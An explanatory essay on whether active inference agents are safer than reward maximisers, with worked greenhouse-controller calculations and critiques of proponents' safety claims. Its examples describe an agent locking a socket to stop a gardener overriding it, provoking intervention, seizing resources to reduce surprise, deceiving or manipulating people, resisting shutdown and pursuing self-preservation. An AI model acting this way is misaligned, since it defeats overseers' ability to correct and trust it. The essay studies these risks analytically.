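# Are active inference agents safer than reward maximisers?

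## How an active inference agent works and where its preferences enter

Active inference is a framework from theoretical neuroscience, developed largely by Karl Friston and collaborators, in which perception and action both serve to make observations probable under an agent's own model of the world. Engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. An active inference agent has a distribution over the states or observations it should bring about and acts to make what happens match that distribution, whereas a conventional artificial agent maximises a reward. Some proponents think this difference matters for safety, and Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, call the framework "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". Critics answer that the preferred distribution is a reward under another name, and that the agent keeps the same motive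 to control its surroundings. Whether the agent is safer depends on exactly what it scores when it compares plans, and on how its preferences enter that score.

### The generative model and surprise

Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, traces the ideas behind active inference back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who thought of perception as unconscious inference. Kenny also traces them to Geoffrey Hinton's group, who saw that approximate inference in machine learning amounts to minimising a quantity with the same form as Helmholtz's free energy in physics. Friston extended these ideas to action. If perceptions are inferences from sensations, an action can count as a prediction that the body makes come true.

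Both kinds of inference need a generative model, the agent's probabilistic account of how the world produces what it senses. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, set out the standard version. It contains hidden states, s, which the agent cannot see directly, and observations, o, which it can. A likelihood, P(o|s), gives the probability of each observation in each state. Transition probabilities describe how each action changes the state, and initial beliefs describe where things stand at the start. ("Belief" in this literature just means a probability distribution.)

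A greenhouse controller is a small example. The hidden state is whether the greenhouse is warm or cold. The observation is a thermometer reading of "warm" or "cold", which is right nine times in ten. The controller starts by assigning the two states equal probability.

Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, −ln P(o). It is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The controller gives a "cold" reading a probability of one half, so that reading has a surprise of 0.69 nats. A reading with a probability of one in a hundred would have a surprise of 4.6 nats.

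To find P(o) exactly, the agent has to add up the probability of the observation over every hidden state that might have caused it. With two states that is trivial. With many it is hopeless: de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the case of a small model with 80 unknown parameters that can each take ten values, where the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. Variational free energy gets round the sum. The agent keeps a provisional distribution over hidden states, Q(s), and computes

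F = E( ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s) ) = KL( Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) ) − ln P(o)

Here E is the average over Q, and P(o, s) is the joint probability of the observation and the state, which the agent gets by multiplying likelihood and prior. P(s|o) is the exact probability of the state given the observation, according to Bayes' rule. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The agent can calculate the middle expression without knowing P(o). Because a KL divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprise, so *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines variational free energy as an upper bound on surprise.

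Suppose the thermometer reads "cold". While the controller still holds even odds, F is 1.20 nats. Updating to the correct belief, 90% cold, lowers F to 0.69 nats. F can't fall further because 0.69 is the surprise itself, and perception can only close the gap between the bound and the surprise. To lower the surprise, the agent has to act to change which observations arrive.

### A principle about things that persist, and a recipe for agents

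Two different things go by neighbouring names here, and claims about safety tend to slide from one to the other.

The free energy principle is a general description of systems that persist. In de Vries's summary, it starts from three assumptions: that a system and its environment change with some randomness, that the probabilities of their joint states settle into a steady pattern, and that the system and its environment affect each other only through a boundary between them. It follows that the system tends to drift back towards its more probable states, and can be described *as if* it minimised free energy. de Vries adds that the dynamics do not require reading the system's internal states as beliefs. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which gives no instructions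 for throwing a ball. They accept that, as a mathematical statement, it is not falsifiable. A theory becomes falsifiable only when someone commits to a particular generative model.

For building agents, active inference is a method in which the designer writes down a model and a set of preferences, then runs a fixed procedure for choosing actions. Kenny observes that people usually conflate active inference with the free energy principle, and derives a working version for discrete states without using the principle.

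The word "preferences" means different things in the principle and the recipe. In the principle, a system's preferences summarise where it actually spends its time. An animal "prefers" a body temperature of 37 °C in the sense that animals of its kind are found near 37 °C for as long as they live. In the recipe, the designer chooses the preferences, and the procedure runs equally well whether they are sensible or disastrous. The fact that living things stay within bounds therefore doesn't show that a machine with preferences chosen by a designer will do so. The 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues moves from the principle to the recipe within a few pages. It begins with a derivation from physics about macroscopic biological agents and ends by recommending the framework for work such as robot-assisted surgery, on the grounds that users can state the agent's goals explicitly and that its decisions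 are risk-averse. Those may be real advantages, but they would have to come from the scoring formula and the preferences, since the physics applies to dangerous systems as well as harmless ones.

### Prior preferences

The designer sets the agent's target through its prior preferences, which are a probability distribution over observations, written P(o|C), or sometimes over hidden states. C stands for the parameters that define this distribution. In the greenhouse example, the designer might give "warm" readings a preferred probability of 0.8 and "cold" readings 0.2.

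In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues describe preferences as an "optimism bias" in the agent's model. The agent treats the sensations it prefers as more likely than it otherwise would, so it also finds the courses of action that lead to them more plausible. Without some such bias, an agent that minimised surprise might do best in a dark, silent room. Any kind of observation can be preferred, and Sajid and colleagues treat a reward signal as just another observation. They also note that a designer can turn a table of utilities into preferences by exponentiating the utilities and rescaling them to sum to one.

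*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the literature often writes P(o) both for the preferences and for the probability that the model gives to an observation, although the two generally differ. After its "cold" reading, the controller is 90% sure that the greenhouse is cold. If the heater stays off and nothing changes, it forecasts another "cold" reading with a probability of 82%. That reading has a surprise of 0.20 nats under the forecast but 1.61 nats under the preferences. What it means for an active inference agent to "avoid surprise" therefore depends largely on which distribution is used to measure surprise, and planning uses the preferences.

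Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the literature has paid hardly any attention to how a designer should choose C. They tested four agents in a simple grid world, with either hard or soft goals and with or without a series of intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their environment worked. So even in a toy problem, how the designer specifies the preferences changes how the agent behaves and what it learns. An agent can also learn its preferences from the outcomes it reaches. Sajid and colleagues consider this a strength, but concede that such an agent may settle into a niche that looks counter-intuitive to a reinforcement learning researcher, or even one that minimises reward.

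### Expected free energy

Variational free energy deals with an observation that has already arrived. To compare plans, the agent needs a score for observations that lie in the future, and this is the expected free energy, G. Lower is better. The agent computes it for each policy, π, which in this literature means a sequence of future actions. For preferences over observations there are two common ways to write it:

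G(π) = KL( Q(o|π) ‖ P(o|C) ) + E( H(P(o|s)) )  (risk plus ambiguity)

G(π) = − E( ln P(o|C) ) − E( KL( Q(s|o,π) ‖ Q(s|π) ) )  (minus extrinsic value, minus epistemic value)

Q(s|π) and Q(o|π) are the agent's predictions of states and observations if it follows π, and every average E is taken over those predictions. H is entropy, the average surprise of draws from a distribution. Q(s|o,π) is what the agent would believe about the state after following π and observing o.

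Risk measures how far predicted observations lie from preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how noisy observations will be as a guide to the hidden state, so it is low in good light and high in fog. Extrinsic value is the expected log-probability of future observations under the preferences, and it most resembles a reward. Epistemic value is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state. This incentive fades as the agent becomes less uncertain.

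The two forms are the same number. Write out the divergence and the entropy in the first, then regroup:

risk + ambiguity = E( ln Q(o|π) ) − E( ln P(o|C) ) − E( ln P(o|s) )

= − E( ln P(o|C) ) − E( ln ( P(o|s) / Q(o|π) ) )

By Bayes' rule, P(o|s) / Q(o|π) equals Q(s|o,π) / Q(s|π), so the last average is the epistemic value. Champion and colleagues give the same proof in full. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) points out that the drive for information is still present in the first form, partly in the risk term and partly in the ambiguity term. It is therefore wrong to read risk as pure goal-seeking and ambiguity as pure curiosity.

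When the designer states preferences over hidden states, risk over states plus ambiguity is only an upper bound on G, as Champion and colleagues show, so the two can rank plans differently. Many models add a third term, novelty, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about its model's parameters.

None of this follows automatically from free energy. Kenny shows that the usual G is not literally the expected value of a variational free energy, and that it can be derived only through approximations that, taken literally, would make states and observations independent of each other. Sajid and colleagues mention a rival formula that subtracts the ambiguity term and yields agents that do not seek information, but they keep the term because they want to model curious agents. That is a reasonable motive, but it makes the score a design choice, so any caution or curiosity the score produces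 is due to the people who chose the formula.

### One decision, step by step

Back to the greenhouse, now with a heater that has three settings. Each policy here is a single action, to keep the sums short.

The controller first infers the state. After reading "cold", it adjusts its beliefs to lower variational free energy and arrives at a 90% probability that the state is cold.

Next, the controller predicts the result of each policy. With the heater off, the greenhouse stays as it is. The low setting leaves it warm seven times in eight, whatever its starting state, and the high setting always leaves it warm. After allowing for the thermometer's errors, the controller forecasts an 18% probability of a "warm" reading with the heater off, 80% on low and 90% on high.

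Then it scores each policy. In nats:

| Setting | Risk | Ambiguity | Extrinsic value | Epistemic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.889 | 0.325 | −1.360 | 0.146 | 1.214 |
| Low | 0.000 | 0.325 | −0.500 | 0.175 | 0.325 |
| High | 0.037 | 0.325 | −0.362 | 0.000 | 0.362 |

Both decompositions give the same G in every row. The thermometer is equally noisy whatever the heater does, so ambiguity is the same for every policy, and the risk term includes all the differences in what the controller would learn.

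In the fourth step, the agent turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, taking the exponential of −G for each policy and dividing by the total. Off gets 17%, low 42% and high 41%. Most implementations first multiply G by a precision parameter, and a higher precision shifts probability towards the policies with the lowest G. At a precision of ten, low gets 59%, high 41% and off almost nothing. Fuller versions, such as the one Torresan and colleagues use, also take into account how well each policy fits the observations so far.

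Finally, the agent acts. It may take the next action of the most probable policy. Alternatively, it may add up the probabilities of all policies with the same next action, then either take the action with the largest total or sample an action using the totals as probabilities. The controller picks the low setting if it uses the most probable policy or the largest total. It then reads the thermometer again and the cycle restarts.

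The number of policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With three settings to choose from at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, so practical agents stop evaluating those that start to look bad. The standard score also treats each sequence as fixed in advance. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes that it therefore does not represent how later actions would depend on what the agent sees along the way. Newer planners represent this dependence but require more computation.

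### What a reward maximiser does at the same steps

A reward maximiser with a model of its world goes through much the same cycle. It infers the state, predicts the results of its actions, scores the actions by expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted, and takes the one with the highest score. (In reinforcement learning, unlike in active inference, a "policy" is a rule that maps situations to actions.) Model-free learners skip the prediction and estimate from experience which actions lead to the most reward. Either kind may get a bonus for exploring, but a designer has to add it, whereas the active inference formula already includes one.

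A reward maximiser that has the controller's model and uses the log-preference, ln P(o|C), as its reward ranks the settings by the extrinsic value column alone, so it chooses high. The active inference controller chose low, and so accepts a cold greenhouse one time in eight. The high setting gives "warm" readings 90% of the time, more than the 80% its preferences specify. Sajid and colleagues say that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution spends time in states in proportion to how strongly it prefers their outcomes. They also say that the distinction is in one sense false, since a reward function can be read as a log-preference and vice versa.

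In the greenhouse example, the agent's moderation depends on the soft target in C, which a designer can easily harden. Even with that target, the gap between low and high is only 0.037 nats, so a softmax at ordinary precision would choose low only slightly more often than high. If the designer had written 0.99 for "warm" instead of 0.8, high would have scored 0.470 against 0.754 for low, where lower is better, and the two agents would have behaved alike.

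Whether either agent is safe depends partly on instrumental control, which means gaining resources, influence or protection from interference because they help with almost any goal. (Torresan and colleagues use "instrumental value" for extrinsic value, which is different.) An agent can seek power without caring about it for its own sake. Suppose that a gardener unplugs the heater every night, that the controller's model includes the gardener, that its actions include locking the socket, and that it plans as far ahead as nightfall. Plans that lock the socket keep the forecast close to 80% "warm" readings, so they score better than plans that leave it open. The reward maximiser would also score the locking plans higher.

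## What proponents say makes these agents safe

Proponents' safety claims vary widely in strength. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) make one of the milder claims in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*. They expect that a computer interface built as an active inference agent would stay stable and controllable in a wide range of conditions, because it would try to remain in "comfortable homeostasis". Their argument is theoretical, and they present no implementation or results. Da Costa and colleagues go further in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. Their "recipe" for safe decisions relies partly on risk aversion and partly on being able to explain an agent's behaviour. They argue that if two active inference agents behave differently, the cause must be a difference in their world models, which an engineer can in principle look up.

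The strongest statements come from VERSES, a Vancouver company that develops active inference software and whose chief scientist is Friston. Its *R&D Overview* lists "intrinsic safety" as a feature of the technology and promises agents that "maximize safety at all levels". In December 2023 VERSES took out a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* asking OpenAI's board to keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. VERSES's *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough* defends the advertisement. It argues that "homeostatic" objectives, which aim to keep conditions stable, are "intrinsically self-limiting", whereas an agent can in principle go on maximising reward without bound. It also suggests that an objective that evolves with the agent's model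 may avoid reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a fixed objective without doing what its designer wanted. VERSES gives arguments for both claims but reports no test of either.

In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), a white paper written largely by VERSES researchers, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues propose replacing the pursuit of a single reward with "satisficing", where an agent meets many constraints well enough. But they describe Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and vague preferences about everything else. If so, a designer can build a reward maximiser inside the framework by giving the agent those preferences, and any safety has to come from giving it different ones. Friston and colleagues concede that the approach does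 not remove the dangers of bias, and that societies will probably need regulation and new social policies as well.

Kiefer, one of the white paper's co-authors, has since expressed doubts. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) describes a powerful text predictor whose outputs affect what it later has to predict. It could learn to commandeer resources so that it received only inputs that were easy to predict. Kiefer jokes in a footnote that "in polite circles, this is called 'active inference'", but the worry is real, because an agent can lower its surprise by taking control of whatever surprises it. Kiefer also argues that agents simulated on digital hardware lack motivation of their own, even when they use the free energy mathematics, and expects them to engage in reward hacking.

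### Harm as surprise, and Asimov's laws

The most detailed proposal comes from Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. Friston is again among the authors. They define the well-being of any agent, including a person, as the log-probability that its own model gives to the data it has received, d, and harm as the negative of that:

well-being = ln P(d) = −harm

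Harm is therefore surprise, in nats, under the victim's own model. If that model is a forecast, a one-in-ten-million lottery win would do 16.1 nats of harm, which is absurd. Da Costa and colleagues avoid this by reading the model as an account of how things should ideally go from the person's point of view, so that welcome events count as probable. But then the same distribution has to represent both what the person expects and what they want. Someone with a chronic illness may fully expect to be in pain tomorrow and still not want it, so the pain counts as almost harmless if the model is a forecast and as harmful if it describes what they want. Da Costa and colleagues defend the definition on the grounds that it is fairly well established in the active inference literature and that simulations based on it reproduce how biological collectives behave under harm.

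They then sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, require it to obey orders, and require it to protect itself, with earlier laws taking priority. For the first law, they take an agent that models another agent's mental state and remove from its expected free energy every external variable except that other agent's harm:

G = KL( predicted harm ‖ preferred harm ) + E( −ln P(o|harm) )

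The designer makes low harm more probable than high harm in the preferred distribution, for instance by making the probability fall exponentially as harm increases. The agent then tries to bring about that distribution and to find out how the person is doing.

A soft target works badly here. Suppose the designer gives no harm a preferred probability of 80%, mild harm 15% and serious harm 5%, and the agent can observe harm exactly, so ambiguity is zero. A plan that guarantees no harm has a G of 0.22 nats. A plan that causes mild harm 15% of the time and serious harm 5% of the time has a G of zero, so the agent prefers it. The designer can fix this by putting 99.9% on no harm, but then the agent behaves much like a harm minimiser and loses the moderation that a soft target was supposed to provide.

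The second and third laws are meant to follow from the first. If disobedience surprises people, it counts as harm, so the robot learns to obey. The robot can't prevent harm if it no longer exists, so it may learn to protect itself. When the robot looks after several people, the sketch treats harm to each of them equally and independently, though Da Costa and colleagues call the choice of joint distribution an ethical and societal question outside the paper's scope.

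These proponents acknowledge that such an agent would do what it thought made people better off, even if they explicitly ordered otherwise. They therefore suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough. They also acknowledge that it might deceive people for their own good, and that modelling other minds does not guarantee benevolence, since a hostile agent could use the same skill to manipulate people. They describe their treatment as conceptual and say that an agent's ability to represent others whose models differ from its own "remains to be developed".

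### Plans scored in words

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes building active inference agents out of large language models. Each agent writes the usual parts of a generative model in English: hypotheses about what it would observe in each state, accounts of what its actions do, preferences, and starting beliefs. To choose a plan, the language model reasons in words about both decompositions of expected free energy and repeats the analysis until they agree. The agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Preferences are passed down and prediction errors are passed up, and an error in a lower agent is supposed to spread only if a higher agent approves.

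Wen claims "stronger theoretical guarantees" than for Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model on written principles, because active inference rests on variational mathematics. It is hard to see how those guarantees would carry over to a language model that judges a plan's expected free energy without computing it. The two decompositions are the same number, so agreement between them shows only that the reasoning is consistent, and the forecasts behind it could still be wrong. Wen acknowledges that the predictions are hypothetical and proposes to test them on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, with added measures of how agents respond to feedback and whether their preferences drift.

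### Copying what people already do

A commenter in an online debate about the free energy principle proposed a simpler method, which is to observe how people make decisions in some area, record how often each combination of action and outcome occurs, and train an agent to reproduce that distribution. On average, the agent should behave like the people it copied, which might be acceptable even if it isn't optimal. To improve on them, the commenter suggested training a second agent to shift the outcomes slightly while keeping the distribution of actions the same, so that it has no drastic actions to take.

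Another participant replied that many human actions are invisible, such as deciding what to think about. Even visible ones are hard to identify in data, because a deliberate movement can look like a jostle. And nobody can use past behaviour to estimate the probability of an invention that no one has made yet. If the second step fixes only how often each action occurs, it would also pass a driver who brakes as often as everyone else but at the wrong moments. This scheme's safety comes mostly from imitating people, and a designer can train a reward maximiser to do that too. The commenter accepted that designers can translate between the two kinds of agent by choosing a suitable reward function and inference method.

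### Five claims and what each one needs

These proposals combine several claims that could be true or false separately.

| Claim | Premise |
|---|---|
| The target is finite, so the agent can meet it | The agent gains nothing by securing the target further once it has reached it |
| The agent avoids improbable outcomes | Its preferences give harmful outcomes very low probability, and its model foresees them |
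| The agent asks before acting | It treats people's wishes as something to find out, and asking is its best way to do so |
| People can inspect its preferences | They can read the preferences and work out what behaviour will follow |
| The agent accepts correction | Its model or preferences make correction a likely event |

A designer can also cap a reward, so a finite target alone doesn't distinguish active inference agents from reward maximisers. Their relative safety depends on whether an agent that has met its target would still benefit from controlling its surroundings.

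For the second claim, *Possible Principles* relies on the risk term. Because risk averages over the agent's own predictions, a plan scores badly if it is likely to produce an outcome that the preferences treat as very unlikely. The size of the penalty depends on the probability the designer assigns to that outcome. Suppose the greenhouse controller prefers 80% "warm" readings, just under 20% "cold", and fire one time in 10,000. A plan that gives 80% warm, 19% cold and a 1% chance of fire has a risk of 0.036 nats, about the same as the high setting's earlier penalty for producing 90% warm readings instead of 80%. To raise the fire plan's penalty to 0.87 nats, the designer would have to set the preferred probability of fire to one in 10⁴⁰. Setting it to zero makes the penalty infinite for any plan with any chance of fire, which may be every plan the controller has.

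Da Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that starts by asking clarifying questions, because in an unfamiliar situation the drive to reduce ambiguity dominates at first. Friston and colleagues say that AI will be closer to genuine intelligence when it takes the initiative to ask people questions. But information has epistemic value whatever its source, so an agent could also learn what someone wants by reading their private messages, or by provoking them and watching what happens. A person's answer changes what the agent tries to achieve only if the agent's preferences refer to that person's wishes.

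Reward maximisers can also be cautious and deferential. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a reinforcement learner that believes rewards might be as low as some large negative number, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of novel schemes that might plausibly end in disaster. A separate rule hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the agent's predicted value drops below a threshold. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that no event with a sufficiently simple description happens under the agent's own policy before it has happened under a mentor's. The proposals for safe active inference described above have no comparable proof.

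### Can people inspect the preferences?

VERSES describes its agents' decisions as "auditable by design" because engineers build the models from explicit labels. VERSES (2023) also announced a framework for explainable agents inspired by introspection. Friston and colleagues say that people can query an explicit generative model and examine its inferences forensically, which they can't do with a black box. De Vries sees a further advantage in making preferences part of the generative model, because engineers then don't need to design a reward separately. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) makes the strongest claim, which is that if an agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or model assumptions and never in its decision mechanism, because that mechanism always optimises expected free energy. That would narrow the search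 for a fault considerably, but practical agents approximate expected free energy and stop evaluating some plans early, so the planner can also be at fault.

The greenhouse controller's preferences are two numbers, 0.8 and 0.2, which anyone can read, but neither is about the gardener or the socket. To discover that the controller would lock the socket, an inspector has to run the planner on the full model and see what it chooses. Being able to do this is an advantage over a model-free learner, which has no such model to run, but a reward maximiser with an explicit model has the same advantage.

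The preferences also get harder to read as the agent gets bigger. Thirty yes-or-no sensors have about a billion possible combinations of readings. A designer who gives each sensor its own preference needs only thirty numbers, but can't specify that an open door is fine unless the alarm is on. Wen, who argues for active inference, concedes that in complex environments numeric preferences are "no more transparent than neural network weights".

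The field doesn't expect powerful agents to come from small labelled models, either. Da Costa and colleagues count generative models with deep neural networks among the promising steps towards highly intelligent behaviour. In *Possible Principles*, they propose that agents learn the structure of their own models. They favour model types that people can interpret and warn that one neural alternative would probably hinder interpretation, but they also want to use deep networks to speed up some inferences. They allow agents to learn preferences from data as well, so an inspection at launch might not describe the agent a year later.

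Wen's remedy is to write everything in English. Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025), in *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent*, have patented a related idea for VERSES, in which people use natural language to specify the agent. Natural language makes preferences easier to write and read, but it doesn't guarantee that the text describes what drives the agent's behaviour. Wen accepts that research on the internal workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language makes a system more transparent, and warns that models trained with Constitutional AI may learn to produce safe-sounding answers with no connection to what they do. The same could happen in Wen's own design, where a language model writes down the agent's beliefs. The preferences can also change, because a high-level agent can create new agents with different ones when prediction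 errors persist. Wen worries that malicious users could exploit readable beliefs and proposes encryption and access controls, which would also limit who can inspect those beliefs.

### Does the agent accept correction?

Wen says the drive to minimise surprise promotes corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. An unexpected correction gives the agent a reason to update its model, but an agent that can act can also reduce surprise by preventing corrections.

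Suppose the greenhouse controller gets one exact reading each night, which shows whether the gardener has overruled it. It can lock the socket, so that the gardener never does. It can leave the socket open, in which case the gardener overrules it half the time. Or it can run the heater so wastefully that the gardener steps in nine nights out of ten. Leaving temperature aside, the expected free energy of each plan depends on how often the controller prefers to see the gardener step in:

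| Preferred share of nights | Lock the socket | Leave it open | Waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Lower values are better, so the controller locks the socket if it prefers interventions to be rare and misbehaves to provoke them if it prefers them to be frequent. It leaves the socket open only in the middle row, where it has no preference between readings and so chooses the plan whose result it is least able to predict. In this example, minimising surprise can favour accepting correction, blocking it or seeking it out, depending on the number the designer chooses. Once temperature counts again, the designer also has to balance that number against the preference for warmth. Someone designing a reward for the same controller would face much the same problem.

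An agent that learns its preferences might come to expect correction after receiving enough of it, but it might also come to expect none if nobody corrects it for a long time. In the Asimov sketch, the robot learns to obey because disobedience causes harm, and it stops obeying whenever it concludes that people would be better off if it ignored them. It would presumably treat an order to shut down the same way.

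Wen expects agents to develop instrumental strategies, including self-preservation and bargaining over resources, and recommends watching for "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out". As safeguards, Wen proposes making agents state their instrumental goals in English, as extensions of their core preferences, and keeping a record of their prediction errors that people can audit. Both safeguards depend on the written preferences accurately describing what the agents do.

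Leventov thinks active inference describes agents more simply than rewards do, but doubts that such agents are corrigible even in principle. In an online comment, Leventov describes them as acting to fulfil their beliefs about what kind of agent they are. A capable agent might read about the free energy principle, conclude that it is an active inference agent, and disregard whatever people tried to impose on it because that would contradict its beliefs about itself. This is speculative, and it would require the agent to hold those beliefs more firmly than anything its overseers could tell it. But the same mechanism appears in the top row of the table, where the controller locks the socket because it prefers the gardener to step in only rarely.

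## Formal results on whether preferences are rewards

A short formula converts between preferences and rewards, so choosing preferences raises similar problems to designing rewards. But the formula covers only part of the score an active inference agent gives its plans, and several of the safety claims depend on the part it leaves out.

### Turning preferences into rewards

To get rewards from preferences, take logarithms. To get preferences from rewards, exponentiate and rescale so that the results sum to one:

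r(o) = T ln P(o|C) + constant

P(o|C) = exp( r(o)/T ) / Σ exp( r(o′)/T )

The sum is over all possible outcomes o′. The temperature T sets how sharply differences in reward translate into differences in preference.

Suppose three outcomes have preferred probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. With T at 1 and the constant at zero, their rewards are about −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. Exponentiating the rewards gives back the original preferences. Adding 10 to every reward gives the same preferences, because the extra factor cancels when the exponentials are rescaled to sum to 1.

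The preferences depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the same three rewards become preferences of about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0001. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the temperature, so it may change how an active inference agent behaves, though it doesn't change how an ordinary reward maximiser behaves.

Log-preferences can't exceed zero, but any reward function over a finite set of outcomes also has a maximum. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) accepts that in computational models the preference distribution works much like an ad hoc reward function, although the designer builds it into the agent.

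### When an active inference agent maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when the two kinds of agent act alike. They start with a simple problem. There are finitely many states and actions, the agent sees the true state and knows how its actions change it, and it plans a fixed number of steps ahead. They turn rewards into preferences with the formula above, which gives

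G(π) = − E(r)/T − H( Q(s|π) ) + constant

The agent therefore favours both high reward and varied future states, and the temperature sets their relative weight. Da Costa and colleagues let the temperature fall towards zero, so that the preferences concentrate on the most rewarding states. They prove that any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy in this limit also maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie on expected reward, the agent picks the one with the most varied future states, which they describe as keeping its options open.

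A stricter standard is Bellman optimality, which requires a rule for acting that yields at least as much expected future reward as any other rule, from every state and at every time. The standard planning scheme meets it when the agent plans one step ahead, but Da Costa and colleagues show that this guarantee does not extend to longer horizons, because the scheme compares action sequences fixed in advance. Suppose the greenhouse has two valves, only one of which feeds the heater, and the controller has two moves left. It can open a panel that shows which valve feeds the heater and then turn a valve, or it can light a stove that works six times in ten. A fixed sequence must specify the valve before the panel is open, so it succeeds only half the time and the stove looks better. A planner that takes into account what it will see can turn whichever valve the panel indicates, so it expects to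 succeed every time.

A newer scheme called sophisticated inference plans in this second way. It works backwards from the last step, assuming that the agent will choose well at each later step given what it finds there. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the zero-temperature limit this is the same as backward induction, a standard method for finding reward-optimal decisions, so it is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. Their results extend to agents that can't see the state directly but infer it exactly. Practical versions infer it approximately, so the reward they collect depends on how good the approximation is.

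These theorems show that a designer can build a reward maximiser within active inference by making the agent want only maximum reward. The recursive planning that makes such agents more competent also brings them closer to maximising reward. The theorems don't show that agents with softer preferences act the same way.

### Any agent can count as an active inference agent

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, by Da Costa and colleagues, claims more broadly that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the paper's physical assumptions behaves identically to an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. The main assumption is that a sufficiently detailed account of what happens outside the agent determines what the agent does.

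A simplified version of the argument, leaving aside the agent's past, takes one line. If each outside path s goes with exactly one course of action a, then P(s) = P(a) P(s|a), and so

−ln P(a) = ln P(s|a) − ln P(s)

Averaging both sides over the paths that follow action a turns the right-hand side into the KL divergence between those paths and the paths that the whole system tends to take. Da Costa and colleagues interpret the system's usual paths as the agent's preferences. The left-hand side is smallest for the most probable action, so the agent's most likely actions have the lowest expected free energy, whatever those actions are.

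An agent that floods the greenhouse nine times in ten thus has an expected free energy of 0.11 nats for flooding it and 2.30 nats for leaving it dry, so on this reading it prefers floods. The theorem redescribes an agent's behaviour in terms of preferences. An engineer can use it to infer those preferences, but it gives no reason to expect them to be good.

Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, connect the two frameworks in a more practical way. Reinforcement learning often relies on a value function, which estimates the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. Shin and colleagues show that expected free energy obeys almost the same recursive equation with the sign reversed. An agent can treat it as a negative value function if it gets this reward at each step:

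reward = ln P(o|C) + ln( Q(s′|o) / P(s′|s,a) )

Here s′ is the next state, P(s′|s,a) is the forecast of that state and Q(s′|o) is the agent's belief about it after observing o. An ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning, which learns from experience how good each action is, can then minimise expected free energy. Shin and colleagues also had agents learn their preferences from expert demonstrations, with results comparable to those of established methods for inferring rewards from behaviour.

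The first part of this reward is the log-preference. The second part depends on the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, so two agents can reach the same outcome and get different rewards.

### What the translation leaves out

The greenhouse controller picks the low setting because it has the lowest expected free energy, but no reward for thermometer readings alone would make low the single best setting. The controller's forecast chance of a "warm" reading on low lies between those for off and high. Whatever rewards a designer attaches to "warm" and "cold", the expected reward is linear in the chance of "warm", so the best setting must be off or high, unless all three tie.

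Writing out the full score shows where the difference comes from:

G(π) = − E( ln P(o|C) ) − H( Q(o|π) ) + E( H(P(o|s)) )

The first term is the translated reward. The second favours plans whose predicted observations have high entropy, and the third, ambiguity, offsets the part of that entropy that comes from sensor noise. The last two terms sum to minus the epistemic value. When the agent sees the state directly, ambiguity is zero, so the epistemic value equals the entropy.

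The entropy term makes the agent match a distribution of outcomes instead of always pursuing the one it prefers most. In the three-outcome example, if the agent sees the outcomes directly, it might choose between a plan that guarantees the best outcome and one that produces all three with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. A reward maximiser chooses the guarantee, because its expected reward is −0.11, compared with −0.36 for the mixture. The matching agent chooses the mixture, because its expected free energy is zero, compared with 0.11 for the guarantee, and so accepts a 1% chance of the worst outcome.

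Matching has only a small advantage if the agent has a clear favourite outcome. Compared with guaranteeing that outcome, matching gains the agent at most −ln p, where p is the outcome's preferred probability. This is 0.11 nats when p is 0.9 and 0.001 nats when p is 0.999. The advantage therefore shrinks as designers raise p, as Torresan and colleagues did for some of their grid-world agents.

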